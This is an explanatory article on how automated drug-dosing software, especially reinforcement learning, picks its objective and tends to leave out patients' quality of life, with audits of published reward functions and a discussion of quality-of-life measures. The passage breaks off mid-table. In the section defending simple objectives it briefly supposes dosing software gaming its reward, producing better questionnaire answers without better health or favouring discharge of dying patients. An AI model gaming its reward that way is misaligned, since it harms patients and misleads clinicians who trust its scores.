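# Building quality of life into automated drug dosing

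## How software chooses a drug dose

Automated drug dosing uses software to work out how much of a drug a patient should receive, and when. Some systems only suggest a dose, which a clinician then accepts or changes. Others set the dose themselves. An insulin pump for type 1 diabetes, for example, may adjust its dose every five minutes without anyone's approval. Both kinds of system need an objective, which is a goal stated precisely enough to compute. Developers have mostly chosen survival, tumour size or a laboratory value such as blood glucose. They usually leave out health-related quality of life, even though the dose can change it a great deal. Health-related quality of life means how a person's health and treatment affect their symptoms, functioning and wellbeing, as judged by that person. Attempts to include it draw on pharmacology, health economics, trial statistics and machine learning.

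### Why the dose matters

Most drugs help only within a limited range of concentrations in the body, which pharmacologists call the therapeutic window. Below it they do too little, and above it they do harm. Heparin, which stops blood from clotting, has a narrow window. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much causes bleeding. *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism* puts the range at 0.3 to 0.7 units per millilitre on the anti-factor Xa assay, a common blood test. Patients respond differently to the same dose, and each patient's response changes over time, so staff have to keep measuring and adjusting.

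The relation between exposure and effect often follows an S-shaped curve. *Ferroptosis, mitochondrial stress and redox imbalance*, a theoretical paper on one class of cancer drugs, writes it in the classical form:

$$\text{Effect} = E_{max}\,\frac{C^{n}}{EC_{50}^{\,n} + C^{n}}$$

Here *C* is the patient's exposure to the drug, *E*max is the largest effect the drug can have, *EC*50 is the exposure that produces half that effect, and *n* sets how steeply the curve rises. Benefit and toxicity each have their own curve. Dividing the *EC*50 for toxicity by the *EC*50 for benefit gives a therapeutic index. If the index is well above one, the drug can treat the disease at doses too low to cause serious harm, but if it is near one, no dose can treat the disease without also causing serious harm.

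In an invented example where *n* is 2 and the *EC*50 is 10 for benefit and 40 for toxicity, raising exposure from 20 to 40 increases benefit from 80% to 94% of its maximum and toxicity from 20% to 50%. Doubling exposure again, to 80, adds about four percentage points of benefit and thirty of toxicity. So even for a drug with a comfortable index, raising the dose eventually adds mostly side effects.

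With older chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells, a higher dose tended to shrink the tumour more, so it made sense for doctors to give as much as patients could tolerate. The standard target was the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose whose rate of severe early side effects stays under a set limit. *US FDA's Dose Optimization Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments of Oncology Approvals* explains that this reasoning fits newer targeted drugs badly because, as the dose increases, their benefit can level off early while toxicity keeps rising. Patients also take these drugs for much longer, so long-term tolerability matters more.

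### Kinds of automated dosing

The oldest method is the fixed protocol, a set of if-then rules that staff follow on paper or on a screen. *Implementation of a Standardized Nurse‐Guided Heparinization Protocol Improves Anticoagulation* describes one for left atrial ablation, a catheter procedure on the heart. Every patient first gets 5,000 international units of heparin. Once the catheter has crossed into the left side of the heart, the patient gets another 1,000 units for every 10 kg of body weight above 50 kg, so a patient who weighs 80 kg gets 3,000 more. Nurses then measure clotting time every 20 minutes and give set top-up doses to keep it above 300 seconds, without having to ask the physician.

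Intensive care units have long handled insulin in the same way. According to *Space GlucoseControl system for blood glucose control in intensive care patients*, the flow charts became harder to use as they became more complex, and hospitals began to turn them into software. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Guided Insulin Infusion in Critically Ill Patients Promotes Safety* describes one such calculator, which is built into the hospital's record system and which staff use across the whole health system. It sets the infusion rate from the current glucose reading, its rate of change and any change in feeding.

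Fixed rules are easy to check, but they give the same dose to any two patients with the same weight and the same reading. Dosing tables for heparin bring more people into range, but *Guidance for the practical management of the heparin anticoagulants* reports that more than a quarter of patients in clinical trials still had out-of-range results with a table in use.

Model-informed precision dosing tries to fix this by fitting a pharmacological model to the individual. The software chooses a first dose using a population model, a set of equations that describes how quickly people of a given age, weight and kidney function clear the drug. When the laboratory reports a measured concentration, the software uses Bayes' rule to weigh the reading against the population average, updates its estimate for this patient, and calculates the dose that should reach the target exposure.

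In a hypothetical case, the target exposure is 500 mg·h/L over a day, and the patient's estimated clearance is 4 litres of blood an hour. Daily exposure at steady state equals daily dose divided by clearance, so the software proposes 2,000 mg a day. It then uses a blood sample to revise the clearance estimate down to 3 litres an hour. The same dose would now produce an exposure of about 667 mg·h/L, so the software cuts the dose to 1,500 mg.

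Hospitals use this method for a few drugs. In *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, Alghamdi (2026) found 15 studies that documented routine use, all from 2020 or later. Eleven concerned vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. With this method, more patients generally reached the target exposure, and some studies also reported less kidney injury. The review did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias, so the clinical benefit is less certain than the improvement in drug levels.

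A survey by Alghanem, Downes and colleagues (2026), *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, gives a rough idea of uptake. Of 190 clinicians, 157 knew of such software and 102 used it, nearly always for vancomycin. The survey reached clinicians through professional societies, several of them devoted to pharmacology or drug monitoring, and most respondents worked in teaching hospitals, so uptake in ordinary hospitals is probably lower. The most common complaint was the price of a licence.

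Automated insulin pumps work much faster. A sensor under the skin reads glucose, an algorithm computes a dose, and the pump delivers it. Many of these pumps use model predictive control, which forecasts glucose and picks the insulin rate that keeps the forecast closest to the target. Others use proportional-integral-derivative control. As *From algorithm to alarm* explains, that method responds to how far glucose is from the target, how much deviation has built up over time, and how fast glucose is changing.

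These devices are on the market, and good trial evidence supports them. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which users spent about 11 percentage points more of their time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual target range, or roughly two and a half extra hours a day. With most of the pumps, users still have to enter the carbohydrate in each meal.

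In reinforcement learning (RL), the software learns a dosing rule from the rewards that follow earlier decisions, instead of using a rule written by hand. This learned rule, called a policy, uses the current information about a patient to choose a dose at each decision. RL is attractive because it treats the whole course of treatment as one linked problem, in which today's dose changes which doses will be safe or useful next month. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews many studies, including one of an RL system for infliximab in children with Crohn's disease that chooses both the dose and the time until the next infusion.

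Very little of this work has reached patients. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) looked at 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 in which software learned from existing data. Forty-five tested the software only on historical records, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in people. In cancer, *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* describes reinforcement learning chemotherapy controllers that still treat only simulated patients.

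Automated dosing is most advanced for insulin. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reported in 2023 on 16 hospital patients whose average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L under an RL system. The trial had no comparison group, so ordinary ward care may account for some of the fall. Larger randomised trials have tested machine-learning dosing in the broad sense. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) review seven trials in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. In one, a software adviser did no worse than senior endocrinologists over five days, with patients' glucose in the target range 76.4% of the time under the software and 73.6% under the endocrinologists. The seven trials cover several different techniques, however, and provide little evidence about RL in particular.

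Algorithms also choose doses for clinical trials, where the aim is to find one dose for a whole group of future patients. The traditional "3 + 3" design, for example, raises the dose in groups of three patients until severe side effects recur.

### States, actions and rewards

A cancer example in *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* (Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) illustrates most of RL's vocabulary. The *state* is the information the software has about the patient at a visit: age, laboratory values, tumour size and side effects so far. The *action* is the dose, which the software sets between 0 and 100% of the full amount. The patient's condition then changes, and the software receives a *reward*, a number that is higher for better outcomes. A *policy* specifies which dose to give in each state.

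The software tries to maximise the sum of rewards over the whole treatment. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write the sum as:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

In this formula, *r*ₜ is the reward after decision *t*, *T* is the last decision, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number above 0 and at most 1 that shrinks later rewards. Because the effects of a dose are never perfectly predictable, the software maximises the expected value of this sum, which is its average over the ways the treatment could go.

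The discount factor, γ, can change which dose the software chooses, even for the same patient and drug. Suppose, with invented rewards, that a full dose gives a reward of 5 at the first visit and then 1 and 1 as side effects build up, while a reduced dose gives 2, 3 and 3. With γ at 0.9, the full dose totals 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 6.71 and the reduced dose totals 2 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 7.13, so the software chooses the reduced dose. With γ at 0.5, the totals are 5.75 and 4.25, so it chooses the full dose.

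To find a good policy, many systems estimate the value of each action in each state, that is, the discounted reward they can expect from taking it and then acting well afterwards. Q-learning, the commonest method in the chemotherapy studies that Eckardt and colleagues reviewed, corrects these estimates one decision at a time:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

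The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the best action *a′* in the new state *s′*. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward that sum. For example, if the old estimate is 6, the reward is 2, the best next value is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1 (all invented numbers), the sum is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 6.05. After enough such corrections in every state, the software can look up the best dose in its table of estimates.

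The method assumes that the current state includes everything in the patient's history that affects what happens next. If a drug damages the heart in proportion to the total amount a patient has ever received, the state has to include that total. Otherwise the software cannot distinguish a patient near the safe limit from one on the first cycle. The method also needs data on many doses given in many conditions. A program can learn a board game by making millions of bad moves, but nobody can ethically experiment that way with chemotherapy, so researchers rely on simulators and old records instead.

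### Who decides what counts as a reward

A designer has to choose the reward by deciding which events earn points and how many. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Riachi and colleagues describe a system that received +100 if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died. This scheme is clear and easy to compute, but it ignores secondary aims such as a shorter hospital stay. Among the cancer studies that Eckardt and colleagues collected, one rewarded a smaller brain tumour, another used white blood cell counts to limit toxicity, and a radiotherapy study balanced tumour control against damage to healthy tissue.

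Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues observe in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (2025) that many researchers define the reward as longer survival, although tolerability, cost and quality of life also matter to a treatment plan. Including these in the reward requires deciding how much weight to give each. Zhao argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) that such weights reflect judgments about severity and trade-offs, and that researchers should record who chose the objective and whose outcomes it counts.

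People also choose the target in simpler systems, where the choice is easier to overlook. The target is a clotting range in a heparin protocol, a level of drug exposure in a vancomycin program and a glucose level in an insulin pump. There are good reasons to use laboratory values, which are quick to measure and track real harm, but they are still proxies for the quantity that matters.

In an invented example, a cancer drug comes in three doses, and doctors know the average survival and average health utility for each. Health utility measures the value of a health state on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Health economists combine it with time to get quality-adjusted life years.

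| Dose | Survival | Health utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 months | 0.80 |
| Middle | 23 months | 0.72 |
| High | 24 months | 0.55 |

*All figures are invented.*

The first dose increase adds three months of life and lowers utility by 0.08, while the second adds one month and lowers it by 0.17. Each utility is an average over the whole survival time, so the table does not show whether the bad months come early or near the end.

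## What a single outcome leaves out

If the software in the three-dose example maximises survival, it chooses the high dose to gain one extra month. It would still choose that dose if the health utility there fell from 0.55 to 0.05, because its objective contains only survival. Clinicians and patients can look for similar gaps in a real system by comparing what its reward measures with what the dose does to a person.

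### How to audit an objective

The audit starts with a list of everything that a change in dose could improve or worsen for the patient. For chemotherapy, the list would include length of life, pain from the tumour, nausea, tiredness, numb hands, infections and days spent in hospital. The auditor then reads the reward formula and marks each item as counted directly, counted through a proxy, or missing.

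Dosing software can track a symptom without being designed to relieve it. It may receive a pain score at every visit but use it only to predict death. Pain is then part of the state but not of the reward, so the software will choose doses that relieve pain only when those doses also help the patient survive.

If the last reward comes when the patient leaves hospital, nerve damage that appears a month later cannot affect the learned policy. How the developers tested the system also matters, because a good score on the same reward they used for training is no evidence about the outcomes that reward leaves out.

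### Survival after sepsis

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, the sepsis system with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The researchers built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient with 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and treatment so far. At each step, the software could choose among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

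All 48 variables belong to the state. The reward comes once, at the end, and depends only on whether the patient was still alive 90 days after admission. If *p* is the chance of survival, the expected reward before discounting is:

$$100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100$$

A score of 50 therefore means a 75% chance of survival. Komorowski and colleagues estimated a score of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the treatment doctors gave. Even if these estimates from old records are accurate, they show an advantage only in survival.

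The AI Clinician would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in the test data. High doses of these drugs can cut off the blood supply to fingers and toes. A patient who survived but lost several fingers would count as +100, the same as one who recovered fully.

Two decisions about the data narrowed the objective further. The researchers tested the system on 79,073 admissions from a second database, which did not include survival at 90 days, so they used survival to the end of the hospital stay instead. Someone who went home and died a week later therefore counted as a survivor. They also left out patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. That makes sense for a system meant to learn how to prolong life, but it removes many of the patients for whom survival was no longer the goal.

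Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, objected that "not all survivors are the same". People who survive sepsis often return to hospital and tend to die earlier than others, so a designer may need to consider how healthy they are when they leave. The paper then proposes a different objective, which is the chance of leaving intensive care alive:

$$\prod_{t}(1-h_t)$$

Here *h*ₜ is the chance of dying during step *t*, and the symbol in front means the software multiplies the terms together. With invented risks of 2%, 1% and 1% over three steps, the chance of leaving alive is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96%. A doctor can interpret that number more easily than a discounted sum of rewards.

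Nanayakkara compared this method with an ordinary reward of +1 for release and −1 for death, using records of 18,472 sepsis patients. Under the ordinary reward, patients in their last 24 hours of life still had a median score above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method separated them much better from the patients who survived. The original objection still applies, however, because the new method counts someone who leaves intensive care severely disabled the same as someone who leaves in good health. The outcome is also now measured when the patient leaves the unit instead of at 90 days.

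### A reward for comfort

An objective based on how the patient feels can be just as narrow. Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine*, trained a system on 6,843 hospital admissions in which patients had received intravenous morphine. Every hour the software chose one of 14 dose levels, from nothing to more than 20 mg. The reward gave equal weight to pain, heart rate and breathing rate:

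$$r = \tfrac{1}{3}\,r_{\text{pain}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,r_{\text{heart}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,r_{\text{breathing}}$$

The pain term is 1 − 2*p*/10, where *p* is the patient's pain score from 0 to 10, so it runs from +1 with no pain to −1 with the worst pain. The term for breathing uses the number of breaths per minute, *b*:

$$r_{\text{breathing}} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(b-12)}} - \frac{2}{1+e^{-(b-20)}} - 1$$

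The breathing rate term is close to +1 in the middle of the normal range of 12 to 20 breaths per minute and close to −1 well outside it. The heart rate term works the same way for 60 to 100 beats per minute. Morphine can slow breathing enough to kill, so the formula needs to balance relief and safety, but putting numbers into it suggests that it does this less well than it appears to.

| Pain score | Breaths per minute | Reward for the hour |
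|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.31 |

*Invented patients, each with a heart rate of 80. The rewards follow from the published formula.*

The patient with no pain and four breaths a minute is in immediate danger, yet scores slightly higher than the patient in severe pain who is breathing normally. The breathing term levels off near −1, so slowing from eight breaths a minute to four lowers the reward by only about 0.01, while one extra point of pain lowers it by 0.07. The reward has no separate penalty for death, although the software also adds up rewards over later hours, so the consequences of an overdose might still lead it to avoid one.

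Doctors gave morphine in 5.8% of the hours in the test data, whereas the software recommended it more continuously. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues point out that this agrees with earlier studies of continuous infusion. A simpler explanation may be that the reward increases with every hour without pain and subtracts nothing for the morphine itself. Constipation, itching, confusion and being too drowsy to talk to visitors don't affect the reward unless they change the pain score or one of the two vital signs. The researchers acknowledge that the reward should cover a broader range of goals.

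### Tumour size and total dose

Recent cancer work has kept to a narrow set of outcomes as well. In September 2026, Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning*, compared two chemotherapy controllers on 100 simulated patients. One, called DQN, picks from seven fixed dose levels. The other, TD3, can choose any dose between zero and the maximum. Both try to control a tumour made up of 21 groups of cells with different degrees of drug resistance. Written simply, the reward at each step is:

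$$r = -\left(w_{\text{tumour}} \times \text{tumour burden} + w_{\text{drug}} \times \text{dose}\right) \times \text{length of step}$$

There is another penalty for the tumour that remains after ten years. The dose appears in the formula as a proxy for toxicity, with a weight of 4,000. Kidane and colleagues chose their weights to match earlier mathematical studies of tumour control. The audit of this reward looks like this:

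| What the dose changes for a patient | Place in the reward |
|---|---|
| Size of the tumour | Counted at every step and again at the end |
| Length of life | Only through the size of the tumour |
| Side effects | Only through the total dose |
| Timing and duration of side effects | Missing |
| Pain, tiredness and daily activities | Missing |
| Time spent on treatment | Missing |

Because the drug penalty depends only on the total dose, a dose of 3 for one year and a dose of 1 for three years both have a penalty of 12,000. A patient would probably find these two treatments very different, and might be able to tolerate only one of them.

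The penalty also did little to reduce the dose. A patient on the maximum dose for all ten years would receive 30 units. The average was 27.1 units under TD3 and 27.7 under DQN, both more than 90% of the maximum. DQN's total dose varied less from patient to patient. TD3 shrank tumours by 84.1% on average and DQN by 82.8%, a statistically significant difference. The simulation does not relate this difference of 1.3 percentage points to how long patients live or how they feel, so it gives no grounds for preferring either controller on the patient's behalf.

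### A penalty for treatment burden

A study of ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the large bowel, shows the effect of adding a penalty for treatment itself. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) used the records of 1,181 patients taking Chinese herbal medicine to prevent flare-ups. At each visit, the software could recommend reduced, standard or intensified treatment. Its basic reward was the improvement in remission by the next visit.

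With that reward alone, the best of the policies they compared was to intensify treatment for everyone at every visit. It scored 0.864. This is the three-dose example again, since an objective that contains only the benefit tends to favour the strongest treatment. Li and colleagues wanted to spare people who were already well, so they chose treatment by a different formula:

$$NB(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \kappa\, b(a)\, g(s)$$

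*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward of giving treatment *a* to a patient in state *s*. The treatment's burden is *b*, *g* measures how inactive the disease is, and κ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is largest when a patient with little inflammation receives intensive treatment. The resulting policy scored 0.552.

The gap of 0.312 measures the amount of remission that patients give up for lighter treatment only if both scores use the same scale, and the paper is unclear on whether they do. It lists both under "estimated mean reward", and its formula for the value of a policy contains no penalty, which suggests that the scale is the same. But the text calls the higher score "raw" and the lower one "burden-aware", as though the researchers had subtracted the penalty from only one of them.

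The mix of recommendations allows a rough check of whether the scores share a scale. Across patients with low, medium and high levels of a stool marker of inflammation, the burden-aware policy recommends intensified treatment about 71% of the time. Giving everyone the same treatment scored an average of −0.669 for reduced, −0.002 for standard and 0.864 for intensified treatment. If each recommendation earned the average for its treatment, the policy would score between 0.49 and 0.54 without a penalty, depending on how often it recommends reduced treatment for the medium group. The published score of 0.552 is close to that range, so the scores are probably on the same scale, although 0.552 could still include a small penalty.

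Both scores, however, are estimates of what each policy would achieve, from a statistical model that Li and colleagues fitted to the records. Doctors had intensified treatment more often for sicker patients, so the records mix the effect of the treatment with the severity of the disease (confounding). The doctors' actual choices also scored 0.063 in the model, almost the same as the 0.061 for random choices. Either the doctors' choices were no better than chance, or the model and its reward left out much of what the doctors were achieving.

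When a doctor's choice happened to match the policy, 70.0% of patients were in remission at the next visit, compared with 59.6% when it did not. The researchers accept that the first group may have done better because they received better care in general. They also list quality of life among the outcomes that their reward omits. The burden in the formula stands for taking many medicines, paying for them and attending safety checks. Its weight depends only on the level of treatment, although two patients on the same treatment may find it very different to live with.

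### The argument over Watson for Oncology

In each of these systems, the designers decided what counted before the software recommended anything for a particular patient. Ethicists have argued about whether this takes something away from the patient, using the example of Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Watson recommended treatments rather than doses, but it also had to rank options that differed in several ways.

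*Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, describes how Watson presented cancer treatments to the doctor. It sorted them into green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended, and ranked them by disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without the cancer coming back. The doctor could also look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

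McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that such a ranking contains a value judgement. Putting disease-free survival first is reasonable, but it is not a medical fact that it matters most. A patient may care more about staying well enough to work, or about avoiding a particular side effect. If the judgement is "fixed and covert", doctor and patient begin their discussion with a list that already reflects someone else's priorities. McDougall saw this as a return to paternalism, in which the medical expert decides what is good for the patient. The paper proposed software that can respond to each patient's values and prompt an explicit discussion of them.

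The charge that the judgement was fixed is convincing, because a single criterion ranked the options for everyone. The judgement was covert for a patient who heard only that a treatment was "recommended", but not for a doctor, who could see that the figures were about disease-free survival.

One of Di Nucci's three objections in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* was that McDougall's argument confuses artificial intelligence with machine learning, the narrower category of software that learns patterns from data. The terminological point is right, and it helps to locate the problem. A paper flow chart that ranked treatments by disease-free survival would raise the same concern without any machine learning. The correction therefore broadens McDougall's argument without refuting it.

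Di Nucci also argued that McDougall overlooked how machine learning could use large amounts of data to personalise medicine. That is true of predictions. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states and can recommend a different dose in each. But every recommendation serves the same goal, survival, and more data about a patient's blood pressure will not show whether the patient shares that goal. Personalisation answers McDougall only if somebody also collects data on what patients want.

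The remaining objection was that advice differs from a decision, since a doctor and patient could reject Watson's ranking. This is Di Nucci's strongest point, and it works well for a system whose users have the time and confidence to disagree. In their joint chapter, though, Di Nucci and colleagues accept that advice and decisions lie on a continuum. Watson supported the decision partly by producing its own prioritised list, so a hospital could give it very little influence or nearly complete control. Dosing software covers that whole range. A doctor can question a suggested dose of vasopressor, but no one reviews each dose from an automated insulin pump, so priorities can only be discussed before the pump starts.

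In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes tried to move the dispute forward by separating two kinds of autonomy. Decisional autonomy is, roughly, a person's ability to decide in line with their own values, and practical autonomy is the ability to act on that decision. The way Watson presents its results could affect decisional autonomy, for example if the colour green discourages a patient from considering an amber option. The way it produces its knowledge could affect practical autonomy, because a patient cannot effectively pursue an outcome they care about if researchers have never studied how treatments affect it, however clear the display is.

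Debrabander and Mertes also suggest measuring the effect for Watson by value-congruence, which is whether people end up with choices that match their stated values. Researchers already use this measure to test patient decision aids, such as leaflets and videos that explain treatment options. It would be a clear improvement on the early tests that Di Nucci and colleagues describe, which measured how often Watson agreed with cancer specialists. One of those studies found 83% agreement overall and attributed some of the disagreement to local doctors preferring guidelines from outside the United States. Agreement with doctors is useful evidence about medical quality, but doctor and software could agree on a treatment that the patient would have turned down.

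Value-congruence is also limited, because it requires patients to have reasonably settled values and be able to express them, and it cannot show that a treatment worked. But it turns a philosophical disagreement into something a trial could test, which neither McDougall nor Di Nucci had offered.

### Thresholds in cancer screening

Some philosophers have made a similar argument about software that reads breast scans. These programs typically estimate the probability of cancer, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the clinic calls the patient back for a biopsy. Lowering that threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed cancer would be compared with a false alarm, and patients disagree about that.

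A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If a patient thinks that missing a cancer is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary recall, recalling her is the better choice when the probability of cancer is above:

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

Suppose one woman sets *k* at 9, which gives her a threshold of 10%, and another sets it at 4, which gives her a threshold of 20% (both values of *k* are invented). If both have scans that suggest a 15% chance of cancer, the first should come back for a biopsy and the second should not. Software that used the same built-in threshold for everyone would give one of them the wrong advice, even if its estimate of the probability were perfect.

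The philosophers propose either showing the probability and letting doctor and patient choose the threshold, or adjusting the threshold using a questionnaire about the patient's attitude to risk. The clinic would still need a default for people who have no preference, and the wording of the questions could influence the answers. The argument is very strong for screening, because the software estimates the probability before any value judgement enters, so a designer can change the threshold without changing the estimate.

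Dosing is harder because a policy trained by RL combines prediction and value judgement in one set of learned numbers. The AI Clinician's scores combine the chance of death with the decision that only death matters, so a doctor cannot adjust one without the other. If designers want the system to reflect different patients' priorities, they have to allow for those differences when they write the objective or before they train the system.

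### The case for a simple objective

Many designers still choose survival, for good reasons. Hospitals record death more reliably than nausea or tiredness, and two doctors will rarely disagree about whether a patient has died. Survival is also hard to game. Software rewarded for questionnaire scores might learn to produce better answers without better health, whereas keeping more patients alive is a real benefit in nearly every case. In an emergency such as sepsis, many patients are too ill to answer questions, and survival is usually the first priority for them and their families.

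Adding more outcomes can also make an objective worse. The morphine formula, for example, has terms for comfort and safety, but it ranks a patient who has almost stopped breathing above one in severe pain, an error that rewarding survival alone would avoid. Nanayakkara notes that researchers have mostly improvised the rewards they give during treatment, usually without checking whether the total is a sensible medical goal, and that reasonable-looking rewards have led to dangerous behaviour in other uses of RL.

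Rewarding the software only for the final outcome is simple, but it provides just one piece of information about each patient's long series of doses. The software therefore needs a very large number of records to work out which doses helped.

Survival is also a less clear-cut measure than it first seems. Komorowski and colleagues had to exclude patients whose records did not show whether they had died, and the switch from 90-day to hospital survival changed who counted as a success. A reward for hospital survival is easier to game than one for survival itself, because sending a dying patient home raises the hospital survival rate.

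The defence is most convincing when the illness is short, death is common and the dose has a large effect on it. Sepsis fits that description fairly well, and 18.9% of the patients in the Boston data died within 90 days. The defence is much less convincing for a cancer drug that patients take for years, where two doses may differ by a month of life and a great deal of discomfort. It hardly works at all for colitis in remission, because very few patients die between visits. The reward would be the same for nearly everyone whatever dose they took, so the software would have almost nothing to learn from.

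## Measuring quality of life in a form an algorithm can use

For an illness like colitis, the objective must include a measure of how patients feel, expressed as a number so that software can use it. Researchers can get this number from a questionnaire or from data the hospital already records. Their choice determines which side effects are included and how often the software gets new information.

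### Questionnaires

The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire for people with any illness. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression as they are today, each on five levels from no problems to extreme problems. The answers place the patient in one of 5⁵ = 3,125 health states, and a table called a value set gives a health utility for each state. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* describes a new British table based on interviews with the public. States that people consider worse than being dead have utilities below 0.

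The EQ-5D is the most convenient measure for an algorithm because it gives a single number that software can multiply by survival time. But it is crude, with no question about nausea, tiredness or numb hands, which lower the score only if they cause pain, distress or trouble with daily life. Its questions also cover only health "today", and patients often fill in forms at the clinic just before their next infusion, when the side effects of the last one have had weeks to wear off. *Association of progression-free survival with patient-reported outcomes and survival* covers a trial of the bowel cancer drug panitumumab that collected the EQ-5D once a month, so a bad week in between could go unrecorded.

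Cancer researchers often use the QLQ-C30, a 30-question form from the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC). Nguyen, Nindra and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, gave it to patients in early drug trials at the start of each treatment cycle, and patients took five to ten minutes to complete it. Most of the questions are about the past week. The answers produce 15 scores from 0 to 100, covering areas such as physical functioning, fatigue, pain, sleep and money problems. High scores are good on the functioning scales but bad on the symptom scales, so a program that added them all up would count worse pain as better quality of life.

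Many studies use only the score for overall health, which comes from two questions with answers from 1 to 7:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average answer} - 1}{6}$$

Moving one step on one question changes the score by 8.3 points. Researchers commonly treat 10 points as the smallest change that matters, so a patient has to move at least two steps to reach it. A score of zero means the worst answers on the form and has no fixed relation to death, so an analyst has to convert the score to a health utility before combining it with survival.

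The PRO-CTCAE, from the US National Cancer Institute, covers side effects in more detail. It has questions about 78 symptoms, and researchers choose the symptoms they expect from a particular drug. Depending on the symptom, patients report how often they had it in the past seven days, how bad it was and how much it interfered with their lives. They can do this every week. Each answer gets a score, which for diarrhoea runs from 0 for "never" to 4 for "almost constantly". A published table can combine the answers about one symptom into a single grade. In *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses*, Huynh-Dagher, Duong and colleagues (2025) point out that the table relies on the judgement of clinical investigators alone, which may understate how much a side effect disrupts a patient's life.

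The PRO-CTCAE can miss any symptom that nobody thought to include. In *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors*, Massobrio, Attianese and colleagues (2026) chose 12 symptoms to monitor and added five blank spaces, which patients used to report hearing problems, trouble concentrating and vertigo. The scores also provide no way to weigh one symptom against another, such as whether a week of diarrhoea is worse than a week of poor sleep.

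### Proxies

Developers without questionnaire data have to rely on proxies for quality of life. The simulated chemotherapy controllers used total dose as a penalty. Total dose is available at every decision, but it does not reflect how well a patient tolerates the drug.

Nurses can weigh patients every day, but what the result means depends on the disease. Bernhard, Zahrieh and colleagues (2007), in *Quality of life and quality-adjusted survival (Q-TWiST)*, counted severe weight gain as a side effect of breast cancer chemotherapy, whereas doctors who treat cachexia, the wasting that accompanies some cancers, want patients to gain weight. Even in cachexia, there is little direct evidence that heavier patients feel better. *Quality of life endpoints in cancer cachexia clinical trials* found 18 trials in which treatment improved quality of life, none of which reported a statistical correlation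 between that improvement and other outcomes.

The usual proxy for side effects is the toxicity grade, which clinicians assign at each visit under the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), from 1 for mild to 5 for death. The maximum tolerated dose depends only on severe early events, but *Trends in patient‐reported outcome use in early phase dose‐finding oncology trials* notes that milder side effects can also make a drug hard to tolerate if they last for months. In 2024 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies to include these milder side effects, as Shah describes in *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*.

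### Quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by the health utility of the state in which the person lives it. If a patient goes through several states, analysts add up the results:

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i u_i\, t_i$$

Here *t*ᵢ is the number of years in state *i* and *u*ᵢ is its utility. Two years at a utility of 0.5 are therefore worth the same as one year in full health, an equivalence that some ethicists reject. In months, the three-dose example works out like this:

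| Dose | Survival × utility | Quality-adjusted months |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 × 0.80 | 16.0 |
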